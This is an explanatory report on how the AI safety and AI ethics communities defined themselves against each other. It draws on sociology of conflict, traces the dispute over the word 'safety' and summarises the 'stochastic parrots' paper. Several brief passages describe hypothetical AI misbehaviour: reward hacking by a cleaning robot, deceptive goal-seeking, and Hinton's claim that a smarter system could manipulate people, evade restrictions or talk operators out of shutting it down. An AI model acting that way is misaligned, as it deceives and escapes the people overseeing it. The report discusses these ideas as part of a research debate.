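# How the AI safety and AI ethics communities defined themselves against each other

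## Who are the two communities, and what does it mean to define oneself against a rival?

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and advocates who warn about harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The AI safety community works mainly on preventing catastrophic harm, or a loss of human control, from advanced AI. The AI ethics community works mainly on fairness, accountability, labour, surveillance and power in AI systems already in use. The two developed separately, with different founders, funders and meeting places. They began arguing in public in about 2021, and members of each have since often explained what they stand for by pointing to what they think the other gets wrong. Part of the argument is about real differences over what is dangerous and what to do first, but part of it looks like plain dislike. Separating the two requires some history, a little sociology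 and a standard applied consistently across cases.

### Where AI safety came from

The AI safety community began with a worry about machines that did not yet exist. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, asked what would happen if someone built a "superintelligence", a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything. Both saw this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises Bostrom as arguing that the possible outcomes range so widely, from benevolent to catastrophic, that research on keeping such a machine to human purposes, known in the field as "alignment",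 has to come before the machine. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and that humanity would not survive it.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which it does so competently that it uses up everything people need to live. The goal isn't malicious, but it leaves out most of what people care about, and the machine is capable enough for that omission to be disastrous. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this idea to many readers, though it gave working programmers little they could apply in their jobs.

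*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities, supplied the missing work. The paper lists five engineering problems and illustrates them with a cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because the shortest path runs through it (negative side effects). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may stop looking (reward hacking). Its owners cannot check every decision it makes (scalable oversight). It should not experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). Roytburg and Miller trace several of these problems back to the philosophers. They link side effects to the paperclip machine, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's stories of deceptive goal-seeking, and oversight to the supervision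 of a superintelligence. Their history is fair, but all five problems can arise without a superintelligence, and many engineers worked on them without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

Much of AI safety's early funding and many of its people came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in the strong version of the view, the most important one. On this view, even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction matters a great deal. Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the field's largest early funder.

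Universities mattered less to the AI safety community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, shedding academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. The researcher Shazeda Ahmed, who studied the community with colleagues at Princeton, identified four main areas of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. An insider's complaint, *AI safety undervalues founders*, argues that these circles valued rigour, moral scruple and the technical feats of a "lone genius" above building companies or coordinating people. The post is a plea for more entrepreneurs, so its account should be discounted a little, but it fits a community whose typical question was technical and could be worked on alone: how do you specify a goal that a very capable system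 cannot satisfy in some disastrous way?

### Where AI ethics came from

The AI ethics community began by examining products already on sale. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so they assembled their own from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The programs' error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. A single figure for overall accuracy would have hidden this gap. Much later work in the field uses the same method of taking a system in use, breaking down its errors by who is harmed, and naming the company. Journalists at ProPublica had done something similar in 2016 with software that American courts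 used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend.

Roytburg and Miller trace the ethics community's intellectual roots to applied ethics, critical theory (a tradition that studies how institutions keep some people in power), and science and technology studies, which treats a technology and the society around it as one object. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for an old inequality that the system has absorbed and now repeats at scale. Both communities use the word "alignment", but in the safety literature the hard part is getting a machine to hold to an objective at all, whereas ethics researchers first ask whose objective it is and who will be accountable when someone gets hurt.

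Two academic conferences for the field first met in February 2018. One, now called FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), published *Gender Shades* at its first meeting. The other is AIES, the conference on AI, ethics and society. The field drew support from university posts, American foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, and technology companies' own research departments, whose involvement later caused trouble.

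The labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are imprecise, and people came to fight over the word "safety" itself. On the simplest definition, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which makes Buolamwini and Gebru safety researchers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealing but argue that it is in tension with how many safety researchers and organisations describe their field.

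Individual researchers are also hard to sort into two communities. Roytburg and Miller classified 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by whether they matched safety keywords, ethics keywords or both. Fewer than one paper in ten matched both. But of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used both kinds of keyword across their work, while 27 per cent had used only safety terms and 22 per cent only ethics terms. The method exaggerates the overlap, since one stray keyword in one paper can put an author in the mixed group, and the same study reports that most co-authorship stays on one side. Still, many people fit both labels, and others who work on AI's harms, such as security engineers, trade unionists and lawyers, may identify with neither. Claims about what "the safety community" thinks are nearly always about its more prominent members.

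### How groups draw lines against rivals

Most academic fields avoid conflict with their neighbours by ignoring them, so separate origins alone do not make two communities rivals. Sociologists have studied what happens when fields stop ignoring each other, and a few of their ideas will be useful here.

Thomas Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) describes how scientists appeal to the public for authority, money or independence by selecting characteristics of science that set it apart from some other activity. Gieryn called this boundary-work. His main case is John Tyndall, a physicist and popular lecturer in Victorian London. Tyndall described science as empirical and practically useful when he was competing with the churches, which held authority over education and questions of nature. Engineers took the credit for the Industrial Revolution, so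 to distinguish science from their work he described it as theoretical and as a noble pursuit that needs no practical use to justify it.

Gieryn does not call this dishonest. Science is both empirical and theoretical, and Tyndall chose which true description to emphasize according to the rival he was facing. Someone doing boundary-work can therefore be sincere, and even accurate, when their account of a field seems to suit the needs of the moment a little too well.

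Another of his three cases is closer to the AI dispute, because both sides in it claimed the same title. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists said that reading character from the bumps on a skull was a science. Anatomists replied that phrenology was too vague to test, served religious and political ambitions, and appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, answered that the experts already held phrenology in contempt and could not judge it fairly, and he invited his audiences to look for themselves. The anatomists won. Combe failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section on phrenology. The anatomists had careers to protect, but they were also right that skull bumps don't reveal character. Evidence that a group gains from drawing a boundary therefore doesn't settle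 whether the boundary is in the right place.

Randall Collins (2002), in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, goes further and argues that opposition drives intellectual life. He bases this on a comparative history of philosophers in Europe and Asia. He describes any field as an "attention space" with room for only a few positions that people notice, usually three or more and rarely as many as six. He calls this the law of small numbers. A thinker gets one of these places by giving others something to argue about, and so develops a position partly in response to the rivals it has to differ from. On his blog, Collins writes that creativity "is negating what exists". His example is the 1930s, when the logical positivists, who dismissed as meaningless any claim that nobody could check by logic or observation, faced the existential phenomenologists, who started from lived experience.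 Each school embodied what the other most despised in philosophy. Yet their leading figures, Rudolf Carnap and Martin Heidegger, came out of the same network of teachers.

Rivalries can be more bitter when the two groups are intellectually close. The bitterest quarrel Collins recalls from his own discipline in the 1970s was between two schools that both studied how people construct everyday social reality. In his paraphrase, the older school's complaint about the newer was "your position is absurd; and also we said it first."

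Collins also argues that such rivalry is most hostile when each faction has secure support of its own and doesn't need the other, and when politics gets involved. In ninth-century Baghdad, the caliph used prison and threats of death to force one school's theology on teachers who had their own base of support. In Islamic Spain, by contrast, Muslim and Jewish scholars served at the same small courts, moved between them, and argued much less bitterly. By 2018 the two AI communities had separate funders and venues, which on Collins's account made bitter rivalry more likely, but they did not yet have a common audience to compete for.

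Collins's evidence concerns philosophers over many generations, and he largely leaves out the modern natural sciences. Steve Fuller objects that Collins's method shows a field's winners much as they already see themselves, when the sociology of knowledge should look beneath that self-image. AI safety and AI ethics are barely a generation old, so counting schools within them would make little sense. The usable part of Collins's theory is his claim that opponents shape the content of each other's views, which we can check against texts.

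In his 1904 essay *The Sociology of Conflict*, Georg Simmel examined how a fight changes a group from within. He observed that in peacetime, people who disagree can each go their own way, but a fight forces them together, and they must either put up with one another completely or part. When a school class gangs up on a teacher, most private enmities are set aside, but a few pupils who had been content to share a classroom withdraw. Groups in a struggle become intolerant of members who are only partly committed, and their unity often fades once the enemy has gone. Small and embattled groups may even rebuff friendly approaches, as English nonconformists did when the governments of James II and of William and Mary courted them, because a partial concession would tempt the moderates to compromise.

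Half a century later, Lewis Coser built on this in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). He wrote that groups in continual struggle suppress internal dissent until it breaks out as a split or a forced departure. People who belong to several overlapping groups have the opposite effect, because no single conflict involves them completely. Coser also separated realistic from nonrealistic conflict. In a realistic conflict, people want a specific result and would stop fighting if they could get it another way. In a nonrealistic one, they want to release tension, and another enemy would do just as well. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a review of later research, adds that conflict encourages stereotypes of one's own group as well as of the opponents. For AI, this work suggests looking at what happened, once the conflict started, to people who belonged to both communities.

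The last idea comes from research on American voters. Political scientists used to measure polarisation by how far apart people were on policy. *Affect, Not Ideology* (Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, 2012) instead measured feelings, using surveys that asked Americans to rate the parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and to say how they would feel if a son or daughter married a supporter of the other party. *The Group Theory of Parties* reports that warmth towards one's own party has stayed near 70 for decades, while warmth towards the other party fell from 48 in the mid-1970s to about 30 in 2016.

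Iyengar et al. (2019) found only a weak link between people's policy preferences and their dislike of the other party, and the link had hardly strengthened over time. They put more weight on group membership itself, whose effect political campaigns then intensify. In experiments they cite, sorting people by whether they overestimated a number of dots was enough to give them a poor opinion of the other group. Iyengar et al. therefore treat this kind of polarisation as a matter of feeling and identity, separate from disagreement over policy. Mason (2015) describes the result as an electorate that may agree on many things and still cannot get along.

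Affective hostility here means dislike and distrust of a group that go beyond disagreement with what it says. The distinction between hostility and disagreement applies to researchers as well as voters, although researchers have more reason than most people to know what their opponents have written. Among researchers too, hostility can grow without the disagreement widening.

### A yardstick

None of these writers offers a test of whether a quarrel did any good, so the following chapters use a two-part test devised for this report.

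The opposition has clarified something if slogans about doom or hype became testable claims. It has also done so if people traced their disagreements to specific premises, such as the probability of a catastrophe or the moral weight of people not yet born, or if each side can restate the other's view in words that the other accepts. Restating a rival's view this way is hard because a caricature is usually more convenient.

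Three signs would indicate that the opposition has mainly produced hostility. The first is that people judged claims by the supposed motives of whoever made them instead of by the reasons given. The second is that each side's picture of the other is more extreme than what the other says. The third, which draws on Mason and Coser, is that the dislike persists where the two sides have come to want the same policy, since that would mean they were not fighting about the policy.

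Both halves can be true at once, for different people or in different years. The first half is easy to misjudge, because AI systems changed enormously over the period and some claims will have become testable simply through the arrival of new systems to test them on. The quarrel counts as a cause only where pressure from a rival visibly led someone to state a premise, run a test or give up a claim.

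## How did AI safety set itself apart from AI ethics, and who may use the word "safety"?

Safety researchers limited the scope of their subject in 2016, before the public quarrel with AI ethics started. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) covered only "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They listed six related topics that they would leave to others: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They gave each a one-line question and a few references. They called research on these topics urgent and promising, and expected it to overlap with their own.

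"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" put that list under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", so it counted fairness as part of the larger subject even though fairness was not one of its five problems. The list is therefore weak evidence that safety researchers were excluding fairness. The paper also distinguished its work from that of the "futurist community", which included Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes. It said that those institutes had worked at a more philosophical level and had applied little of that work to modern machine learning, and that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative. The paper was for machine-learning engineers, and the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that most academics then dismissed work on existential risk as "very fringe".

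Accidents also include much of what ethics researchers study. As a possible experiment on distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues suggested a speech-recognition system that can detect when its transcription of noisy or accented speech is uncertain. If a system transcribes certain accents wrongly but with high confidence, that is an accident by their definition and also a standard fairness problem.

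Within five years some writers were defining the field much more narrowly. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says that AI safety "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do. The next sentence cites *Concrete Problems* as the landmark paper, even though that paper had distanced itself from superintelligence, an idea close to AGI.

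*Alignment and safety, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, suggests that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their worry respectable by grouping it with problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one insider's reading, but it would explain why the term could cover both a wet mop in an electrical socket and human extinction.

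### Two factions

By 2022, journalists were writing about the divide between the two communities. Piper's Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022) described one group that worked on privacy and bias, such as a system that gives women lower credit limits than men with identical qualifications. The other group worked on alignment because it feared that people would become unable to oversee more powerful systems and would hand the future to machines whose goals they could no longer influence. Piper wrote that the two camps "sometimes stridently dislike each other", in a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce?* (2022) reprints.

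Kelsey Piper thought the quarrel unnecessary. She saw alignment as the problem of bias on a terrifying scale, since in both cases people give decisions to systems they don't understand and can't always audit. She compared AI with climate science, where researchers who project the worst cases don't tell colleagues who study heat waves that they're wasting their time.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, agrees that the two groups should cooperate but calls Piper's argument for it "exactly wrong". Its author describes bias as a bounded problem, because the harm it can do has a limit, and alignment as an unbounded one. The author writes that an AGI that merely reproduced the systemic racism of the United States would be among the best 0.01 per cent of outcomes, but finds this depressing and offers no calculation for the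 figure. People who live with that racism are unlikely to take the comparison as a friendly gesture. The author also sees Google's dismissal of Gebru as bad news for alignment researchers, because a company that won't listen to warnings about a problem as familiar as racism is even less likely to listen to stranger ones.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the hostility comes mostly from ethicists. When he began the essay, he expected to find equal complaints from both camps, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. In his experience, safety people almost never object to the ethicists' work, only to being told to stop talking about extinction.

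He may well be right about which side asks the other to be quiet. But a group that considers its rival's work minor has little reason to ask the rival to be quiet. On effective altruist forums, one commenter said safety people usually saw fairness research as somewhere between "useless" and "negligibly positive", an attitude an ethics researcher could find as insulting as an open attack. Others insisted that plenty of safety people wanted a truce.

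### Hinton and Whittaker

The best-known version of this ranking came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in the spring of 2023 to warn about AI. On 2 May Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) asked him whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton answered that their concerns were rather different from his and not as "existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He also said that it is easier to speak out after leaving a company.

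Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, replied within days in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones, and says the company forced her out in 2019 (Google says she chose to leave). She objected first that she had never seen Hinton at a rally, and that he stayed silent when Google retaliated against her and against Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team with Gebru. Mitchell likewise told Fortune (2023) that Hinton had spent a decade in a position of power at Google without speaking out, even after the company pushed Gebru out. Whittaker thought leaving before speaking out was easier but less effective than staying and refusing, with other employees, to do the work.

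She was also stunned that anyone would say present harms weren't existential, when they fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. She took Hinton to be saying "Those aren't existential to me", because he was rich, had invested in AI start-ups and would suffer only if a science-fiction story came true.

Hinton and Whittaker were using the word differently. As safety researchers use it, Hinton's ranking is close to true by definition, because a discriminatory system can wreck a person's life without threatening the species. Whittaker was asking whose existence counts when someone ranks one risk as more serious than another. Her question is fair, but neither it nor the value of Hinton's investments has any bearing on whether machines could take over.

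On that question she said that she had seen no evidence of a "spark of consciousness" in these models, and that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton had argued on CNN that a much more intelligent system would be good at manipulating people and would program its way around restrictions, but he hadn't mentioned consciousness. Her point about unplugging does address his argument, and *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* includes a reply of sorts from another interview that week, where he said that machines unable to pull levers themselves could get people to do it. Both sides could have pursued a real disagreement over whether an AI system could talk its operators out of switching it off. Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment.

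Later that year he stated the ranking more carefully. In a statement that Häggström quotes, he still considered superhuman machines the more serious threat, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". The criticism may have prompted this addition, though he doesn't mention it there.

### Are the reasons for the line any good?

Hinton's ranking and the forum reply rest on three questions that effective altruists ask about any cause: how much harm is at stake (scale), how few people are working on it (neglectedness), and how much progress an extra person could make (tractability).

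Scale is the strongest of the three, provided that the danger is real. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, so a safety researcher can think extinction unlikely and still put it first. But Whittaker and others regard the danger as largely made up, and someone who puts the chance near zero has no reason to be swayed by the size of the disaster. Even if extinction is the worse problem, that doesn't settle whether the same people could work on both. Piper could accept everything in the forum reply about scale and still hold that learning to audit a credit-scoring system teaches people something useful about auditing a more powerful one.

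The argument that AI safety research is neglected was good in 2016 but is weaker now. Piper wrote in 2022 that fewer AI companies had alignment teams than ethics teams. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Spending on safety research may still be tiny compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable, but the same is true of ethics research, so the comparison can't justify preferring one to the other.

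Some work in AI ethics gives engineers problems they can work on, although many engineers would expect the safety side to be far more tractable. The complaint is that ethics papers tend to end by asking companies to consult affected communities or take responsibility, and a programmer can't write code for that. This is partly right, since an instruction to "be accountable" doesn't specify who has to do what. But the *Gender Shades* audit produced an error rate for each group of faces, and a company can measure the same rates again after changing its program. Fairness researchers have also defined fairness mathematically in several ways. The forum reply to Piper cites a proof that treating groups fairly and treating individuals fairly can conflict irreconcilably. Its author finds this pessimistic, but such a proof requires ideas precise enough for engineers to use. Other recommendations, such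 as a law against some uses of facial recognition, are meant for legislatures rather than engineers.

Alignment is also less purely technical than the complaint assumes. Bostrom has called it "a technical problem", and The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* asks what precisely the technical challenge is. Amodei and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they considered how to stop a robot from knocking over vases. The naive solution is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room's current and starting states, but the robot would then resist every change, including those made by people. A better idea is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The penalty also depends on how the programmer describes the room, because a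 spinning fan can be represented as either a constant feature or a constant change.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" observes that if everyone likes a side effect, the robot has no need to avoid it. The paper's real goal is a robot that understands other people's interests and doesn't harm them. To build one, an engineer must ask whose interests count, which is where ethics researchers usually begin. Safety problems aren't necessarily easier to solve, even if they are easier to state as experiments. As late as 2024 Häggström, who thinks alignment is essential, wrote that nobody had presented a convincing plan for it.

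### How the safety community passes on its beliefs

These arguments seem obvious to many people in AI safety and strange to many outside it. Ahmed and colleagues tried to explain how that came about by treating the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They traced the origins of its three main ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety), then examined its four main areas of activity, from web forums to prize competitions.

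One paper finds that building the AI safety community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. It opens with an imaginary student who joins a university reading group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the online debates, then decides to work on AI risk and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings the student reads research on the community's forums. The same network has supplied the student's moral aim, career and reading. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried widened the network's reach by funding many projects through his FTX Future Fund, and the community carried on after his exchange went bankrupt.

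Some of Transformer's reporting is consistent with this. To join the Alignment Forum, where much of the field's discussion takes place, researchers must win "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." People who say this are unlikely to hear ethics researchers' best objections.

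Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only the AI safety community. AI ethics researchers also have conferences, funders and shared moral convictions, and without a similar study of them, nobody can say whether the safety community is unusual or just newer. The study explains why members of the safety community find the case for extinction risk persuasive, but that case could still be right. Ahmed and colleagues call understanding the community's culture crucial to evaluating its claims, but evaluating them also requires examining the arguments.

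### The contest over the word

As AI products spread, governments and companies began to use "AI safety" for nearly every harm that software might do, and some of the people who had used the phrase longest wanted to reclaim it. Yudkowsky told Semafor's Reed Albergotti that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, recommended that people name the specific harm they mean, such as deepfakes. Albergotti (2024) agreed with them in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. He drew a comparison with the American workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm but doesn't also police discrimination or retrain people who lose their jobs.

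Yudkowsky went further and guessed that people in AI bias research were broadening the word "safety" "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". That is probably not the full explanation. *Alignment and safety, part one* describes people worried about extinction broadening the term themselves years earlier, when a broad meaning was useful to them. The broader meaning caught on, and some colleagues soon called themselves safety researchers without meaning extinction. Some of the people worried about extinction then tried the narrower names "AI alignment", whose meaning also drifted, and "AI existential safety".

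Yudkowsky promoted the name "AI notkilleveryoneism", which was so ugly and specific that others were unlikely to use it for other purposes, such as a bank's lending policy. Few people took it up. Some who shared his worry pointed out that it commits the speaker to claiming that AI might kill literally everyone, when a catastrophe could fall short of that.

Others argued that the narrow meaning of "safety" was the newer one. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked in *Science* in July 2023, "AI safety on whose terms?" In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they wrote that companies and governments use unchecked technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe "means understanding and mitigating risks to those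 values, too". On this view, known as sociotechnical safety, a system includes the software, the institution that runs it and the people it is used on, so testing the software alone cannot establish that the system is safe.

Nelson told Albergotti that safety work had always had a broad scope, first among academics who studied algorithms and then in companies' trust and safety teams. Nelson also said that Britain's new institute had tried to narrow that scope in 2023. Albergotti, however, recalls that for most of the previous decade only a small group of people who worried about catastrophe used the phrase "AI safety", and that people who studied bias thought they worked in a separate field. The two accounts are compatible if Nelson is describing the work people did and Albergotti is describing what they called it.

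In *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Victor Zhenyi Wang compares two American documents to show that the choice of meaning has legal consequences. Under the White House Blueprint, safety depends on whether a system's risks, including discrimination, are acceptable in ordinary use. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed, was mainly concerned with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A system could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for an idea loose enough that groups with different aims can cooperate around it without agreeing on what it means. President Biden's executive order on AI used the word for concerns ranging from civil rights to biosecurity. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, raised the disagreement publicly at the British summit on AI safety in November 2023, making the same point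 as Whittaker. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the fullest philosophical case for the broad meaning of "safety". They distinguish the concept people think they are applying from the one that governs how they sort cases in practice. Many safety researchers would accept the simple definition, which covers any work to prevent harm from AI. In practice, though, they tend to treat bias, privacy, misinformation and the concentration of power as marginal, and catastrophes from future systems or problems that resemble ordinary safety engineering as central. Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept it would be best to have, and choose the broad one that researchers already profess. It shows how the topics are connected. For instance, watching what a system does may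 not reveal whether it is deceiving its users, or whether it discriminates in a way that depends on its inner workings, and tools for examining those workings could help with both. The broad definition also leads people to judge each project by how much harm it might prevent.

They slightly overstate the evidence that researchers already profess the broad concept. They cite the definition in *Concrete Problems*, which covers only accidents and so leaves out people who use AI to hurt others on purpose. Their proposal also leaves much of the dispute unresolved. Even if everyone belonged to one field and judged each project on its merits, they would still have to decide whether a small chance of extinction outweighs a certainty of unfair loans. A shared name would change who gets consulted, since the proposal is to include researchers on both kinds of harm in political conversations about safety.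 This is compatible with Yudkowsky's demand for separate names, because a single field can name its problems separately, as medicine does with cancer and broken bones.

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reached a similar conclusion in *AI safety for everyone* (2025), a systematic review of the research literature. They found a large body of safety work on practical problems in current systems, such as making them robust against deliberate attack. They argue that presenting AI safety as a matter of existential risk alone may keep away researchers who reject that premise, and may lead members of the public who doubt it to resist safety measures they would otherwise accept.

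### The institutes change their names

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

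In March 2024 Albergotti reported that one attendee at a meeting of a White House AI advisory committee worried that putting content moderation under the same heading as bioweapons would turn safety into what conservatives called "woke AI". The American institute's remit then ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. *Alignment and safety, part one* says that roughly this happened, and that the Trump administration and technology companies used safety's association with "woke AI" to dismiss worries about both unemployment and extinction. In its view, early safety work on language models made this easier by concentrating on racial and gender bias.

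That supports defining "safety" narrowly, though less than it seems to. Politicians who dislike regulation could have disliked the word whatever it covered, and the British change came from a Labour government. The post expresses uncertainty about how well the attack has worked.

Ethics researchers had benefited from the broad meaning, because a government body with "safety" in its name had to consider privacy and jobs. In Britain they lost the most from the change to "security", since ministers said the institute would not work on bias. Even before that, a broad meaning of safety could absorb ethics work as easily as promote it. Google, for example, moved 90 per cent of a group that worked on AI ethics into its Trust and Safety team. People worried about catastrophe lost a word they had spent a decade making respectable, but they kept more of their work, because "security" still covers bioweapons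 and cyberattacks. It fits loss of control less well, since it suggests an outside attacker and Yudkowsky has always feared the machine itself.

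## How did "stochastic parrots" turn from a paper into a dividing line?

The two communities disagree about what AI systems can do as well as what "safety" covers, and the phrase "stochastic parrot" has come to stand for that disagreement. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a conference paper about language models, which are programs trained to predict missing or upcoming words. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper lists four authors, one as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The slides for a later talk by Bender (2022), also called *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, list Margaret Mitchell under her real name and credit three more collaborators.

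"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asks whether language models can be too big and gives several largely independent reasons for thinking so. It doesn't discuss superintelligence or extinction.

### What the paper claims

Bender and colleagues start with energy and money. They cite an estimate that training one language model, including an automated search through many possible designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. That procedure was unusually wasteful. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that the researchers who made that estimate put the figure for a version of BERT, the Google model then used in its search engine, at 1,438 pounds, or about two-thirds of a tonne. Bender and colleagues' point about who is harmed doesn't depend on the larger number.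 They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan to suffer the environmental harm from English-language models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. High costs also keep poorer laboratories out of the research.

"Stochastic Parrots" also argues that even a very large collection of web text doesn't represent everyone, because the way it is collected and filtered leaves people out. OpenAI built the data for its model GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Engineers then filtered one widely used dataset by dropping any page that contained a word from a list of about 400, mostly sexual, which removed pornography but also some of what gay and transgender people write for each other. When a dataset is too big for anyone to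 document afterwards, its makers have what the paper calls "documentation debt". The paper proposes that developers collect only as much text as they have budgeted to document.

Models trained on such data repeat its prejudices, and "Stochastic Parrots" argues that testing is unlikely to find them all. Automated toxicity scorers tend to give worse marks to sentences that merely mention marginalised groups. Auditors also have to know in advance which groups to check, and most audits start from the categories in American law. Social movements change what counts as acceptable language, so a model trained on old text can fix older attitudes in place, a problem the paper calls "value-lock". The paper puts "safety" in inverted commas when it discusses verifying a model's safety, because somebody has to choose whose standards the test applies.

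The last claim gave the paper its title. People automatically make sense of a text by imagining what its writer knows and wants to say, even when a machine produced it and nobody meant anything by it. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as joining up pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They worry that readers will trust the result. Israeli police, for example, arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Extremists could also use a model to fill a recruitment forum with invented sympathisers, a misuse that many safety researchers would consider a danger too.

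### The octopus

The claim about meaning rests on an argument that Bender had published a year earlier with Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller 2020; "NLU" is natural language understanding). According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the argument grew out of a long Twitter debate in 2018. Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to convey. They represent meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that someone can use e to convey. Understanding an expression is recovering i from e. A language model trains only on expressions, and Bender and Koller conclude that no quantity of them can teach it which i goes with which e.

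In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the undersea cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

O manages small talk well, since it is mostly social and only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but remembers that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!" and sends that. A may accept the answer, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no recorded message that would work as a reply. A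 would now discover that O is not B, but the bear kills her before she can.

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear example. One of its five answers was to place the sticks over one's head, with the claim that this would stop the heart and remove all fear. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals". The results included seven, six, ten and five, and one was a story with no number. They wrote that GPT-2 could not do this sum, and argued that neither could "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

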